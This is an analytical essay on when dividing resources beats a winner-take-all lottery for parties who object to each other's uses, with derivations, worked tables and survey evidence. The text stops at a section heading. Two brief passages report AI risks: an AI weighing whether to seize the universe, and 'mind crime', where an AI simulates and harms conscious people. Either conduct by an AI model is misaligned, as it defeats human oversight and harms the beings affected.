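# Preferences over other parties' shares and when dividing resources fails as a compromise

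## Dividing resources instead of drawing lots

People with incompatible goals often have claims on the same resources. Heirs inherit one estate, factions compete for one government, and some philosophers have begun to ask who should use the stars if humanity ever reaches them. Two simple arrangements can settle these disputes. In a *split*, or partition, each claimant receives a guaranteed portion and decides how to use it. In a *lottery*, also known as random dictatorship, a draw with odds fixed in advance gives one claimant control of everything. The usual argument for the split is that most people would rather have half of something than an even chance of all or nothing. This assumes that nobody minds what the others do with their portions.

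A *party* is a person, group or value system with a claim on the resources. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the parties are states, companies or individuals who might build one AI system together. Other writers count moral outlooks as parties, even when one person holds several. A party's *share* is the fraction of the resources it controls, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

The lottery matters because it is a decent model of a winner-take-all fight. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) uses it to model two factions racing for total control, each with some probability of winning, and each comparing that gamble with a settlement. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who makes the same point about war, arguing that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated outcome near their odds of victory. A real fight also destroys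 things, so a settlement that beats the lottery should beat a fight at the same odds by a wider margin.

### Two parties with even odds

Suppose two parties, A and B, each have a one-half chance of winning the lottery. To compare a gamble with a sure thing, each party needs to give every outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is by that party's own standards. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

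Suppose each party values its own share s at √s. Getting everything is then worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, so the lottery has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 for each party. An equal split gives each party half for certain, which is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, so both prefer the split.

The result comes from the shape of the square root. The first quarter of the resources raises A's utility from 0 to 0.5, while the second quarter adds only 0.207. Utility that rises more and more slowly is *concave*, and it makes half the resources worth more than half as much to A as all of them. If A started from an equal split and bet its half against the other half, it would gain 0.293 by winning and lose 0.707 by losing, so the bet would be a bad one at even odds.

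One arrangement *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. The comparison here uses expected utility before any draw takes place ("ex ante"), because the winner of a lottery has a utility of 1 afterwards and would not trade it for 0.707. In *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023), a lottery is ex-ante Pareto-optimal if no other lottery gives every agent at least as much expected utility and some agent more. A split can be treated as a lottery with only one possible outcome, so the same definition covers both arrangements.

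An unequal split can also be better for both parties than the lottery. A sure share of one quarter is worth √0.25 = 0.5 to A, the same as the lottery, so A does at least as well with any share of a quarter or more. The same holds for B. Every division that gives A between a quarter and three quarters therefore Pareto-dominates the even lottery.

The range of shares that both parties prefer to the lottery depends on the odds. If A wins with probability p, the lottery is worth p to A, as is a sure share of p². B needs at least (1 − p)², which leaves A at most 2p − p². A party with a one-in-ten chance would therefore gain from any sure share above 1 percent, and its rival would gain from conceding anything below 19 percent. The parties would have to bargain over where in that range to settle. Tomasik expects the outcome to depend on power, with each side's chance of winning as a rough guide,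 and he says that this offends ordinary ideas of fairness.

### When utility is not concave

Different utility functions give different verdicts. Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Cake Cutting*, set out the three basic cases for a resource whose value to an agent depends only on the amount received. With an illustrative function for each, an equal split and an even lottery compare as follows:

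| Utility of share s | Half for certain | Even chance of everything | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s (concave) | 0.707 | 0.5 | split |
| s (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | indifferent |
| s² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 | lottery |

Convex utility is plausible in some cases. Caragiannis and colleagues mention company stock, which can jump in value to an owner whose stake passes half. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and so would rather gamble on getting all the matter there is than accept half of it, though he believes such agents are rare.

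The parties may also value shares differently from each other. Suppose A still values a share s at √s, while B values it at s². An equal split now gives B only 0.25, less than the 0.5 expected from the lottery, so it no longer Pareto-dominates. An unequal split can still do so. If A gets 27 percent and B gets 73 percent, A has about 0.52 and B about 0.53. But this works only when A gets between 25 and about 29 percent, and A will envy B's portion. Caragiannis and colleagues require that neither party envy the other in expectation, and they still find arrangements that beat the all-or-nothing draw for a pair of this kind. In one, the concave agent receives about three quarters of the good with probability 0.7 and a tenth of it otherwise, and the convex agent receives the remainder. The failure of an equal split is therefore weak evidence against dividing in general.

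The evidence that individuals' utility is concave in resources is mostly common sense, but it is strong. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) observe in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. A party with utility like this will settle for a small share. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the point to an AI with a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe. If the AI's utility is linear in resources, only an offer of more than half the universe will keep it from trying, but if its utility is concave enough, a tiny fraction will do.

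The advantage of dividing is less clear when the stakes are largest. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argue that very rich people would end up spending most of their resources on the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, and for some preferences returns may hardly diminish at all. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. The square root does not describe how such a party values resources. A sure half share has no advantage over the draw for them, so dividing would need a different justification.

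### Giving each party the resources it values most

It can come from differences in what the parties want. *Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the cosmos between two kinds of human values. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or having the respect of friends, need only modest resources and concern the near future and familiar places. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are satisfied in proportion to the resources available, wherever and whenever those resources lie. Nearby resources go to mundane values, and distant galaxies and far-off times go to exotic ones. The result is a set of shells around Earth, with recognisably human life at the centre and stranger projects further out.

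*Stratified Utopia* gives a numerical example in a footnote. The mundane party's utility is 100 times its fraction of the nearby resources plus 1 times its fraction of the distant ones, and the exotic party's weights are reversed. If each party takes half of both kinds, each gets a utility of 50.5. An even lottery over everything also gives each an expected utility of 50.5, since the winner gets 101 and the loser 0. If the mundane party takes everything nearby and the exotic party takes everything distant, each gets 100. This division nearly doubles each party's expected utility, even though both utilities are linear and so neither party is averse to risk.

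Nardo also argues that the division is fair. The exotic party values 99 percent of the cosmos at 99 percent of the whole, and the mundane party values the remaining 1 percent just as highly, if it is the right 1 percent, so neither sacrifices much. Nardo gives this outcome only about a 5 percent chance, based on multiplying rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75 percent), that the two clusters have comparable influence when the allocation happens (50 percent), that they still want different resources by then (45 percent), and that the arrangement lasts (30 percent).

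Moorhouse and MacAskill had described nearly the same arrangement two months earlier. In their example, most of society holds fairly common-sense ethical views, and a smaller group believes in total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for. Tomasik puts the Milky Way at 100 to 400 billion stars, and Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars within reach, so the utilitarians give up less than a millionth of the reachable stars.

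This depends on the parties wanting different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that trade would achieve much between two parties if each holds a view that is linear in resources and very particular about how to use them. They add that similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones, since two people who both value worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

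### What the case takes for granted

Every calculation so far has assumed *own-share preferences*, meaning that a party's utility depends only on its own share. A's utility could depend both on the share s that A controls and on what B does with the other 1 − s. The function √s includes only the first, so A is indifferent to how B uses the rest of the resources.

Research on fair division usually assumes that the parties don't care who gets the other shares. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries*, for example, lets an agent's utility depend on how the goods are bundled and which bundle the agent receives, but not on who receives the other bundles. This assumption is harmless when people divide a cake, but not when two siblings divide a farm and one is a committed vegetarian while the other plans to build a slaughterhouse.

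The vegetarian has an *objection*, a preference against something that another party does with its share. Distance does not remove it, even if the shares are in different galaxies. The vegetarian may hate a slaughterhouse two valleys away just as much as a nearby one, despite not smelling or hearing it. *Stratified Utopia* includes "firewalls" that stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning and nobody in the outer shells can interfere. A firewall helps people whom the knowledge would disturb, but not someone who already objects to the distant events themselves when agreeing to the division.

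Some of the proposals state the condition explicitly. Bostrom and colleagues recommend small guaranteed allotments for values that a modest amount of resources can satisfy, but only if those values face "no direct opposition" and compete with stronger ones only for resources. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers whether, if there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, giving the right people a share of space would get close to that limit. It argues that this would work only if the other groups did not produce bad things with their shares. Tomasik compares the problem to pollution, where one trader's activity harms another.

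One of Nardo's readers commented that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". Someone who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering cannot compromise with someone who sees life in a fully AI-managed environment as torture, and the reader thought this was the real difficulty in splitting up the universe. Nardo answered that the claim that mundane and exotic values are compatible covered only the values people actually hold. Nardo added that those who most hate suffering in nature tend to care about scale and the long run, so they would care far more about distant resources than about Earth. Nardo admitted to having no good answer for a party who wants only that no suffering exist on Earth, but thought such parties were rare. Nardo offered contested holy sites as a more common case, since some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, and others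 would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were torn down to make room for it.

The answer only partly addresses the complaint, because it shows which resources such a party would want for itself, while the reader had asked what the party would mind others doing. Someone who cares about suffering at every scale has more reason to worry about what happens in the galaxies that others control.

The reader overstates the case, however, in saying that compromise is impossible. Tomasik's main example is almost the same dispute. Deep ecologists want wild ecosystems left as they are, animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them, and each side has a 50 percent chance of total victory, worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Tomasik sketches a deal in which the welfarists remove about 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, and keep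 some of every species. He values the deal at roughly 60 for each side, compared with an expected 50 from fighting. The numbers are invented, so they show only that a gain is possible. The gain also comes from the two sides agreeing on what will happen to the animals, whereas a plain split would give each side half the wilderness to treat as it liked.

An objection lowers the value to the objector of both the split and losing the lottery, so only a calculation can show which arrangement is better. Anyone drawing up or judging a division needs to do that calculation with the objections included in the utilities. If the plain split fails for some party, it may be possible to repair it by limiting what anyone may do with a share or by compensating a party for giving up a use. If no repair works, something else, possibly the lottery, has to replace the split.

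## Testing whether a split beats the lottery for a party that objects

An objection adds one function to the calculation. Let s be A's share and t be B's, and suppose A's utility is u(s) − d(t), where u(s) is the value to A of its own share and d(t) is the harm to A, by A's own standards, from whatever B does with t. Own-share preferences are the special case where d is always zero. Set u(0) = 0 and d(0) = 0, so that A's utility is zero when A has nothing and B does nothing A minds.

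The derivation below does not come from a published paper. It uses only these definitions and the standard definition of expected utility, and a reader can check it in a few lines.

### Deriving the test

Suppose A wins the lottery with probability p. If A wins, it controls everything and B controls nothing, so A's utility is u(1). If A loses, its utility is −d(1). The lottery is therefore worth

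p·u(1) − (1 − p)·d(1)

The natural split to compare with this gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning. A then has p and B has 1 − p, which is worth u(p) − d(1 − p) to A. A prefers the split when this is the larger number. Collecting the u terms on the left and the d terms on the right gives the test:

[u(p) − p·u(1)] > [d(1 − p) − (1 − p)·d(1)]

The left bracket, A's *gain from certainty*, is how much more A values a sure share of p than a probability p of getting everything, ignoring what B gets. The right bracket, the *extra harm*, is how much more A suffers when B gets a sure share of 1 − p than A would expect to suffer if B had a 1 − p chance of getting everything.

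The usual argument for dividing is entirely about the gain from certainty. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes two states that each value a division by how much of the disputed territory they control. If both have concave utility, both prefer some bargain to war, even if war costs nothing. If war is costly, the same is true of risk-neutral states, whose utility is linear. In his example, two states can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. His model has no term for what a state does with the territory it controls.

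### Harm in proportion to B's share

Suppose the harm to A is proportional to B's share t, so d(t) = D·t, where D is the harm if B controls everything. The split then causes A harm of D(1 − p), and the lottery causes an expected harm of (1 − p)D, so the split adds no extra harm. A party with concave utility gains from certainty, so A prefers the split whether D is 0.1 or 1,000.

A party can hate what B does a thousand times more than it values its own share and still vote to give B a share, because the lottery carries the same expected harm. Suppose the vegetarian's sibling, who plans a slaughterhouse, would kill 1,000 animals a year on the whole farm and 500 on half of it. An equal split means 500 deaths a year for certain. An even lottery means either 1,000 or none, which is also 500 on average. If the vegetarian gives each death the same weight, the objection counts equally against both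 options, leaving only the ordinary preference for a sure half of the farm over an even chance of all of it.

"Proportional" here describes how A ranks gambles, which may differ from a count of deaths. A vegetarian who would accept 500 certain deaths to avoid a 50% chance of 1,000 has a harm function that rises faster than B's share. The extra harm is then negative, so the objection gives A a reason to prefer the split. A can prefer the split even if it likes to gamble with its own resources. If u = s² and d = D·t², A's gain from certainty at even odds is −0.25 and the extra harm is −0.25D, so A prefers the split whenever D is above 1.

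The cancellation also requires A's share to equal its odds. With u = √s and even odds, proportional harm with D = 0.8 raises A's minimum share from 25 percent to about 37 percent, because giving up resources now hurts A both by reducing its own share and by increasing B's. As D grows, A's minimum approaches 50 percent. A strong proportional objection therefore doesn't rule out a split, but A won't accept a share much below its odds.

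### Front-loaded harm

Another vegetarian might object to having any slaughterhouse on the family's land. In this vegetarian's view, killing the first few animals does most of the harm, and killing several hundred more adds little. An equal split guarantees that the slaughterhouse is built, while the lottery gives an even chance that it never is. Dividing the land therefore has a downside for this vegetarian, which may outweigh the benefit of a guaranteed share.

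The table shows three shapes of harm at even odds with u = √s. The gain from certainty is 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207 in every row.

| Shape of harm | Harm from an equal split | Expected harm from the lottery | Extra harm | A prefers the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: D·t | 0.5D | 0.5D | 0 | always |
| Square-root: D√t | 0.707D | 0.5D | 0.207D | if D is below 1 |
| Threshold: D for any amount of the use | D | 0.5D | 0.5D | if D is below 0.414 |

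The usual condition, that each party must care mainly about its own share, is stricter than necessary when harm is proportional and not strict enough when harm is front-loaded. If harm is proportional and D = 10, A cares ten times as much about B's share as about its own but still prefers the split. If any amount of B's use does the full harm and D = 0.5, A cares twice as much about its own share as about B's use but prefers the lottery, which is worth 0.25 to it, compared with 0.207 for the split.

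At even odds, the test requires only D, the harm B would do with all the resources, and f, the fraction of that harm B would do with half of them, rather than the whole harm function. The split causes D(f − 0.5) more expected harm than the lottery. If A says that B having half the resources is 90 percent as bad as B having all of them, A prefers the split only when D is below about 0.52. If half is 60 percent as bad, D can be as high as 2.07.

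A party with linear utility gains nothing from the certainty of a split, so nothing offsets front-loaded harm. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants only paperclips and is twice as powerful as another that wants only staples. If both are risk-neutral, they are indifferent between a sure two-to-one split and a lottery at the same odds. If the staple agent also minded very slightly that any paperclips existed, it would choose the lottery. This matters for very large divisions, where there is some reason to expect utilities to be close to linear.

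### An example where the split fails

From here on, A and B have even odds of winning the lottery, and the proposed split is equal. A values its own share s at √s and suffers a harm of 0.8 if B carries on the objectionable use at all. B values its own share t at √t, will carry on that use with any share it gets, and is indifferent to what A does.

| | Equal split | Even lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.707 − 0.8 = −0.093 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
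| B | 0.707 | 0.5 |

B still prefers the split, but A prefers the lottery, so the split no longer Pareto-dominates. The shortfall for A is 0.193.

Giving A a larger share does not solve the problem. A needs √s − 0.8 to be at least 0.1, which takes 81 percent of the resources. B, which has no objection, still needs 25 percent, so together they need 106 percent. If D were 0.6, A would need only 64 percent, and a 70–30 split would beat the lottery for both. In this kind of case, an unequal split can work for both parties as long as D is no higher than about 0.73.

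Fearon's result doesn't apply here because it assumes that utility is continuous and never convex. Since B's share is whatever A does not have, A's total utility depends only on its own share, s. It is √s − 0.8 for every share short of everything, and 1 for everything, so it jumps by 0.8 when A gains full control. Fearon compares a leader who violates the assumption about risk to a compulsive gambler, but A has no taste for gambling. It takes the gamble because winning everything is the only way to prevent the use it objects to.

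A world without the use is an indivisible good, so getting half of the resources doesn't give A half of it. Fearon doubts that many disputes between states are truly indivisible, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. When they can't, he suggests taking turns or drawing lots, and he cites evidence that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid damaging wars. The lottery has the same function for A. A real fight would be a different baseline because, unlike a lottery, it involves losses. If fighting lowered A's payoff by 0.2, A would narrowly prefer the equal split to a fight.

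Whether A prefers the split also depends on its chance of winning the lottery, p. With threshold harm and a share equal to p, the extra harm is p·D, and A prefers the split only if D is below 1/√p − 1. This limit is 2.16 when p is 0.1, 0.414 when p is 0.5, and 0.054 when p is 0.9. It falls as p rises because a strong party gives up a good chance of preventing the use altogether, whereas a weak party would probably have had to live with it anyway. If D is 0.8, A prefers the split when its chance of winning is below about 31 percent.

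### How common front-loaded harm is

Whether a split beats the lottery depends heavily on the shape of the harm, and there is little direct evidence about which shapes people have. Political scientists and economists have studied the similar question of how a voter's dissatisfaction grows as policy moves away from the voter's ideal. If A's ideal is that B never does the objectionable thing, the distance from that ideal is how much of it B does.

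Models of elections usually assume that a voter's loss grows faster and faster as policy moves away from the voter's ideal. Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, think this is reasonable for economic policy but suggest that moral or religious issues may be better described by front-loaded harm, where the first departure from the ideal hurts most and later ones hurt less. They offer this plausible conjecture as a reason to study a different model, not as a measured result.

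Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When do voters stop caring?*, used the anonymised ballots of millions of people who voted in the 2020 American general election. For California and Colorado, they placed voters on a scale according to their votes on statewide ballot measures, then looked at who skipped particular races or voted unpredictably. California sometimes has two candidates from the same party in a general election. When both were Democrats, the more conservative voters were, the more often they left the race blank, and more liberal voters did the same when both were Republicans. This is evidence against dissatisfaction growing ever faster with distance, which would have made conservative voters care a great deal about which Democrat won.

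The best-fitting curve was a reverse S, in which utility falls slowly near the ideal, steeply in the middle, and then levels off. Harm that follows this curve could favour either the split or the lottery. If B's half share already takes A past the steep part, most of the harm has happened and the lottery may be better. If half is still on the gentle part near A's ideal, the split is better than it would be under proportional harm. The evidence concerns candidates on a ballot, and people may skip a race between two politicians they dislike for reasons that have little to do with how they would feel about a neighbour's slaughterhouse. Still, it is evidence against assuming that each further step away from the ideal always does more harm than the last.

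Some moral theories imply extreme front-loading. *No easy eutopia*, the essay that precedes *Convergence and Compromise* in Forethought's series, considers views that put a ceiling on the total value of good things and an equally distant floor on the total disvalue of bad things, then add the two. Suppose one good society around one star gets halfway to the ceiling. If a civilisation across 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² to bad things, that one star system's worth is enough to get halfway to the floor, so the future loses about half its achievable value. A party with this view would object almost as strongly to a tiny amount of the bad thing as to a galaxy's worth.

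The essay gives a good reason to find such a floor implausible. Once things are bad enough, a view with a floor could recommend adding any amount of further suffering in return for a small quantity of good. Someone who objects to a slaughterhouse for the sake of the animals should therefore object more as more animals are harmed, which makes their objection closer to proportional to the slaughterhouse's scale. Someone who objects to the practice existing at all has no such reason to object more as it grows. If that is right, the parties with the largest objections in absolute terms, such as those who want above all to reduce suffering, may be easier to include in a split than parties with a smaller objection to the mere existence of something. But the essay also mentions evidence that people's willingness to pay for charitable programmes is often insensitive to the scale of the benefit, so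 a person's stated objection may be front-loaded even when the reason for it is not.

### What B would do first

The shape of d(t) depends on B as well as on A. Suppose A measures harm by counting animals, so that harm is proportional to the amount of the use. A still has to know how much of the use B would choose with a given share, which depends on B's priorities.

If the use A objects to is B's first priority, B will do it in full even with a small share. Suppose it takes a tenth of all the resources, and B spends everything beyond that on other things. B then does as much of it with half the resources as with all of them. A's harm is the same for any share of a tenth or more, so it looks like threshold harm even though A is fully sensitive to how much of it B does.

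The opposite happens when the objectionable use is a luxury for B. Suppose B gets √a from spending an amount a on ordinary needs and 0.625b from spending b on the objectionable use. The marginal value of ordinary spending starts well above 0.625 and falls to that level when a reaches 0.64. B therefore spends 0.36 on the objectionable use if it gets all the resources, but nothing if it gets a sure half share, which spares A completely.

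Keeping the total harm at 0.8 if B controls everything, A's results at even odds are as follows:

| B's priorities | A's utility from an equal split | A's utility from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The objectionable use comes first | −0.093 | 0.1 |
| The use takes a constant fraction of any share | 0.307 | 0.1 |
| The use is a luxury | 0.707 | 0.1 |

The lottery column is constant because B gets either everything or nothing, so the order of its spending makes no difference there, but that order completely changes the verdict on the split. The way to judge a division is therefore to ask what B would do with the share on offer, not what it would do with all the resources.

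Moral and ideological projects may be luxuries. Tomasik expects parties to satisfy their most important concerns first. In a theory of voting by Enke, Polborn and Wu (2022), people give moral considerations more weight relative to material ones as their income rises. They use this to explain why more rich than poor people vote against their material interests. If A objects to something B does out of conviction, giving B a modest share might leave it too busy with its own needs to do it.

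The spending of the very rich gives weaker support. Forethought puts the combined wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion and their philanthropy at about $50 billion a year. At a 5 percent return, that wealth would yield some $800 billion a year, so philanthropy takes up roughly 6 percent of the income, and people who could easily afford to put their convictions first mostly don't. B might therefore need a very large share before it bought a luxury, or might never buy one. But philanthropy is a poor stand-in for everything a party might do out of conviction, and it includes many things nobody objects to.

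Whether a share is small also depends on the size of the whole. One percent of a farm will not support many luxuries, but one percent of the reachable galaxies would cover every ordinary human need many times over. B would then spend nearly all of its share on its luxury, so the amount of that use would be almost proportional to the share. At that scale, the troublesome uses are those that B wants only in a fixed, modest amount. Nardo's mundane values are of this kind, and a party that holds them would carry out all of its practices with a tiny fraction of the cosmos. If A finds one of those practices abhorrent, cutting B's share from 50 percent to 1 percent would not reduce how much of it B does.

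### Better than the lottery is not the same as acceptable

The test only compares the split with the lottery, and both can be very bad for the party that objects. With proportional harm and D = 10, an equal split is worth −4.29 to A and the lottery −4.5. The split passes, but A would much rather nobody had the resources.

These numbers are measured from zero, which is the value to A of an outcome in which it has nothing and B does nothing objectionable, for example because everything goes unused. *No easy eutopia* similarly sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The value of any future between them is the probability at which a gamble between the best future and extinction would be equally good. A can find D by asking how likely winning would have to be before it preferred the draw to leaving everything unused. The answer is D/(1 + D), so if A says 44 percent, D is about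 0.8.

On this scale, the lottery in the running example is worth 0.1 to A, slightly better than nothing, and the split is worth −0.093, slightly worse than nothing. But the lottery's 0.1 is an average, and A has an even chance of ending up at −0.8. A could reasonably consider the lottery better than the split and still find it unacceptable. Conversely, A might be content with a split that fails the test, such as the one with D = 0.5 and threshold harm, which is worth 0.207.

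Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about trade between moral views. Some views count good and bad things separately and set no effective limit on how bad things can get. On such a view, the future is probably worse than nothing if even a small but meaningful share of its resources goes to carrying out threats, despite the gains from trade. Anyone judging a division should therefore report each party's utility under both the split and the lottery, as well as which is higher.

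### What the formula leaves out

Writing A's utility as u(s) − d(t) assumes that nothing in A's share affects how bad A finds B's use. Some parties would reject this assumption, and might instead subtract the bad things from the good things first and then value the net total. *No easy eutopia* calls this joint aggregation, and it can change the numbers considerably.

With square-root harm and D = 0.8, an equal split is worth √0.5 − 0.8√0.5, or 0.141, if A values the two parts separately and adds them. Equivalently, A's half contains 0.5 units of good, B's half contains 0.32 units of bad, and A takes the square root of each before subtracting. If A subtracts first, the split is worth √0.18, or 0.424. The lottery is worth 0.1 by both methods, because the outcome is all good if A wins and all bad if B wins, so there is nothing to offset. The separable formula therefore understates the appeal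 of dividing to a party that offsets bad things against good ones before taking the square root. The essay questions this joint aggregation because a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into an excellent one.

The interaction can also make a split worse for A. A might enjoy its own half less because of what B does with the other half, or B's activity might physically damage A's share. The value of s then depends on t, so A has to work out its utility for the actual pair of shares instead of adding two separate terms.

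The formula also covers only two parties. Suppose ten parties have equal odds and equal shares, A has threshold harm, and only one of the other nine would put a share to the use A objects to. The split raises the chance of that use from the lottery's one in ten to certainty. A gains √0.1 − 0.1, or 0.216, from being certain of a share, and the extra harm is 0.9D, so A prefers the split only if D is below 0.24. If all nine others would carry on the use, and one instance is as bad as nine, the lottery already makes it 90 percent likely, and the limit on D rises to 2.16. So when any amount of a use does the full harm, a split is hardest to defend against an objection to a use that almost nobody else wants.

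## Identifying what parties object to in each other's shares

A farmer may object to a neighbour's slaughterhouse because animals suffer in it, because its waste gets into a shared stream, or because the owner is an old enemy who would grow rich from it. Moving the slaughterhouse ten miles away resolves the objection about the stream but not the other two. The harm function d(t) also differs between these objections, so anyone applying the test has to identify what the objector minds before estimating how much they mind it.

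| What A minds | How the harm grows with B's share | Whether distance helps |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering of beings in B's share | In proportion if A counts victims; mostly at the start if A cannot accept even one | No |
| Taking part in something wrong | Mostly at the start | Yes, because a separate share ends A's part in it |
| The loss of a place or the existence of a practice | Often mostly at the start | Only if A minds knowing about it |
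| An attack on A's own share | As a rising chance that A loses what it has | Yes, if defence is easier than attack |
| B's success | In step with B's own utility | No |

### Suffering inside another share

Farm animals are easy to find, but if B's share is a large part of a galaxy, most of the minds in it may be computer programs, and outsiders may have no way of telling how B treats them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes one such danger, which he calls "mind crime". A powerful AI trying to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, experiment on them, and delete them afterwards. All of this would happen inside the machine, so B could do it without breaking any rule that only protects borders.

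In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out that there could be enormous numbers of digital minds, since a computer can copy a program in minutes. These minds might also run thousands of times faster than a brain and have more intense experiences than any human. Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is how much such minds could gain from resources, and they suggest dividing resources as a compromise. If digital minds got 99.99 percent of everything and humans got 0.01 percent, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and ordinary humans might still get over 90 percent of what they want because the total would be so large.

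A party worried about suffering has more reason to object to another party's share, even a small one. By the estimate that Bostrom and colleagues cite, 0.01 percent of the reachable stars is at least 100 trillion stars. A cruel party with that share could cause more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

A also can't rely on the victims to complain. Forethought notes that designers could make digital minds that never protest, and that even enjoy servitude that might still be bad. People who suffered slavery and discrimination could strike and argue, and the campaigns against both depended heavily on them. Chickens can't do either, and farmers now slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year.

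Neither distance nor a firewall helps a party that cares about the victims, because the victims suffer just as much out of sight. One can check whether A is such a party by asking if it would be satisfied never learning what B was doing. A party that cares about the victims would say no.

Some people object instead to benefiting from another's suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and a few citizens leave when they find out, without freeing the child. Perhaps they object only to living off its suffering, in which case a separate share gives them all they want.

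How the harm grows with B's share again depends partly on B's priorities. If the victims are B's workforce, doubling B's resources probably doubles the number of victims. If B is an AI that simulates people to learn about psychology, it needs only enough simulations to finish the research, so it might run as many with half the resources as with all of them. In either case, for someone who thinks that a single tortured mind spoils the whole arrangement, most of the harm comes with the first resources B uses this way.

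### Disagreement about who suffers

Parties can agree that suffering is bad but disagree about where it occurs. Forethought gives the example of two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on which brains or other physical structures produce happiness most efficiently, and on which experiences are best. Similarly, A may think B's simulated workers are slaves who can suffer, while B sincerely thinks they are software that feels nothing.

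The expected harm to A depends on how likely A thinks it is that the workers are conscious. Suppose A would suffer a harm of 1.6 from any use of the workers if they were conscious, and none if they weren't. If A thinks the chance of consciousness is 50 percent, the expected harm is 0.8, as in the running example, and A prefers the lottery. When the lottery has even odds, the split passes if the expected harm is below 0.414, so A would accept it if the chance of consciousness were below about 26 percent. New evidence about consciousness could therefore change whether a division passes, in either direction, without changing anybody's values.

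### The Babyeaters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines an extreme version of this conflict. A human starship meets an alien species, the Babyeaters, who eat most of their own children. The children are conscious and die slowly. The Babyeaters consider this practice the foundation of morality, and they pity humans for letting their children live and urge them to adopt it. They do not want to eat human children themselves. If each species had preferences only about its own share, the two could divide the stars and ignore each other.

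The humans in the story can't do that, and they object no matter how far away the children are. But suppose each species had an even chance of winning everything, and the humans gave each child equal weight. If Babyeaters with half the stars ate half as many children, the objection would cancel out, as it did for the vegetarian who counted deaths, and the humans should prefer the split.

Many readers will find that conclusion repellent. They may really be objecting to signing an agreement that guarantees the eating, or they may care much more about whether it happens than about how often. Either would make the harm front-loaded. Anyone interviewing a party about its objections should present this case, or a similar one, and ask whether the party accepts the arithmetic.

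The story also has a third species, which has abolished pain among its own members and is as appalled by ordinary human suffering as the humans are by the Babyeaters. A party that objects to how others live may find that another party objects to its own way of life.

### How much people care about what they will never see

Economists have tested whether ordinary people, and not only philosophers, care about distant things by asking them to put a price on places they don't use. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed 1,043 American households and published the results in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). Interviewers described a fleet of escort ships that would prevent a similar spill over the next ten years. They then asked each respondent whether they would vote for it at a one-off tax, randomly set at $10,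 $30, $60 or $120. About two thirds said yes at $10 and about a third at $120. The median household was willing to pay roughly $30.

So the concern is common but weak. A typical household then earned about $30,000 a year, so $30 was about a tenth of one percent of its income. As a rough equivalent, suppose A holds half the resources and would give up a tenth of one percent of its share to stop what B does. With utility √s, giving that up would lower A's utility by about 0.00035. A threshold objection must reach 0.414 for A to prefer an even lottery, which would take nearly 1,200 separate objections of that size.

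The translation could easily be off severalfold. People tend to promise more in surveys than they pay when the money is real, about three times as much on average in a review by John List and Craig Gallet (2001). In the other direction, people usually demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it, about seven times as much on average according to John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002), and a party to a split is like someone who has to accept a loss. Even a tenfold error would leave the objection at about 0.004.

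An oil spill is also a mild thing to object to, so the survey gives little idea of what people would pay to stop torture. Rich parties with nothing else left to buy might pay a great deal. Still, the survey supports a presumption that most objections to distant things are too weak to make a division fail, so a planner should concentrate on finding the few strong ones.

There is also some evidence about how objections grow with quantity. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Taken literally, these answers imply that the first one percent of the deaths does about nine tenths of the harm. But Carson (1997) listed some thirty surveys in which people offered more money when the quantity was larger, so the bird results may reflect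 how hard such questions are to answer as much as what people value. A planner who hears that a small amount is nearly as bad as a large one should ask again with the quantities side by side.

### Replicators that cross between shares

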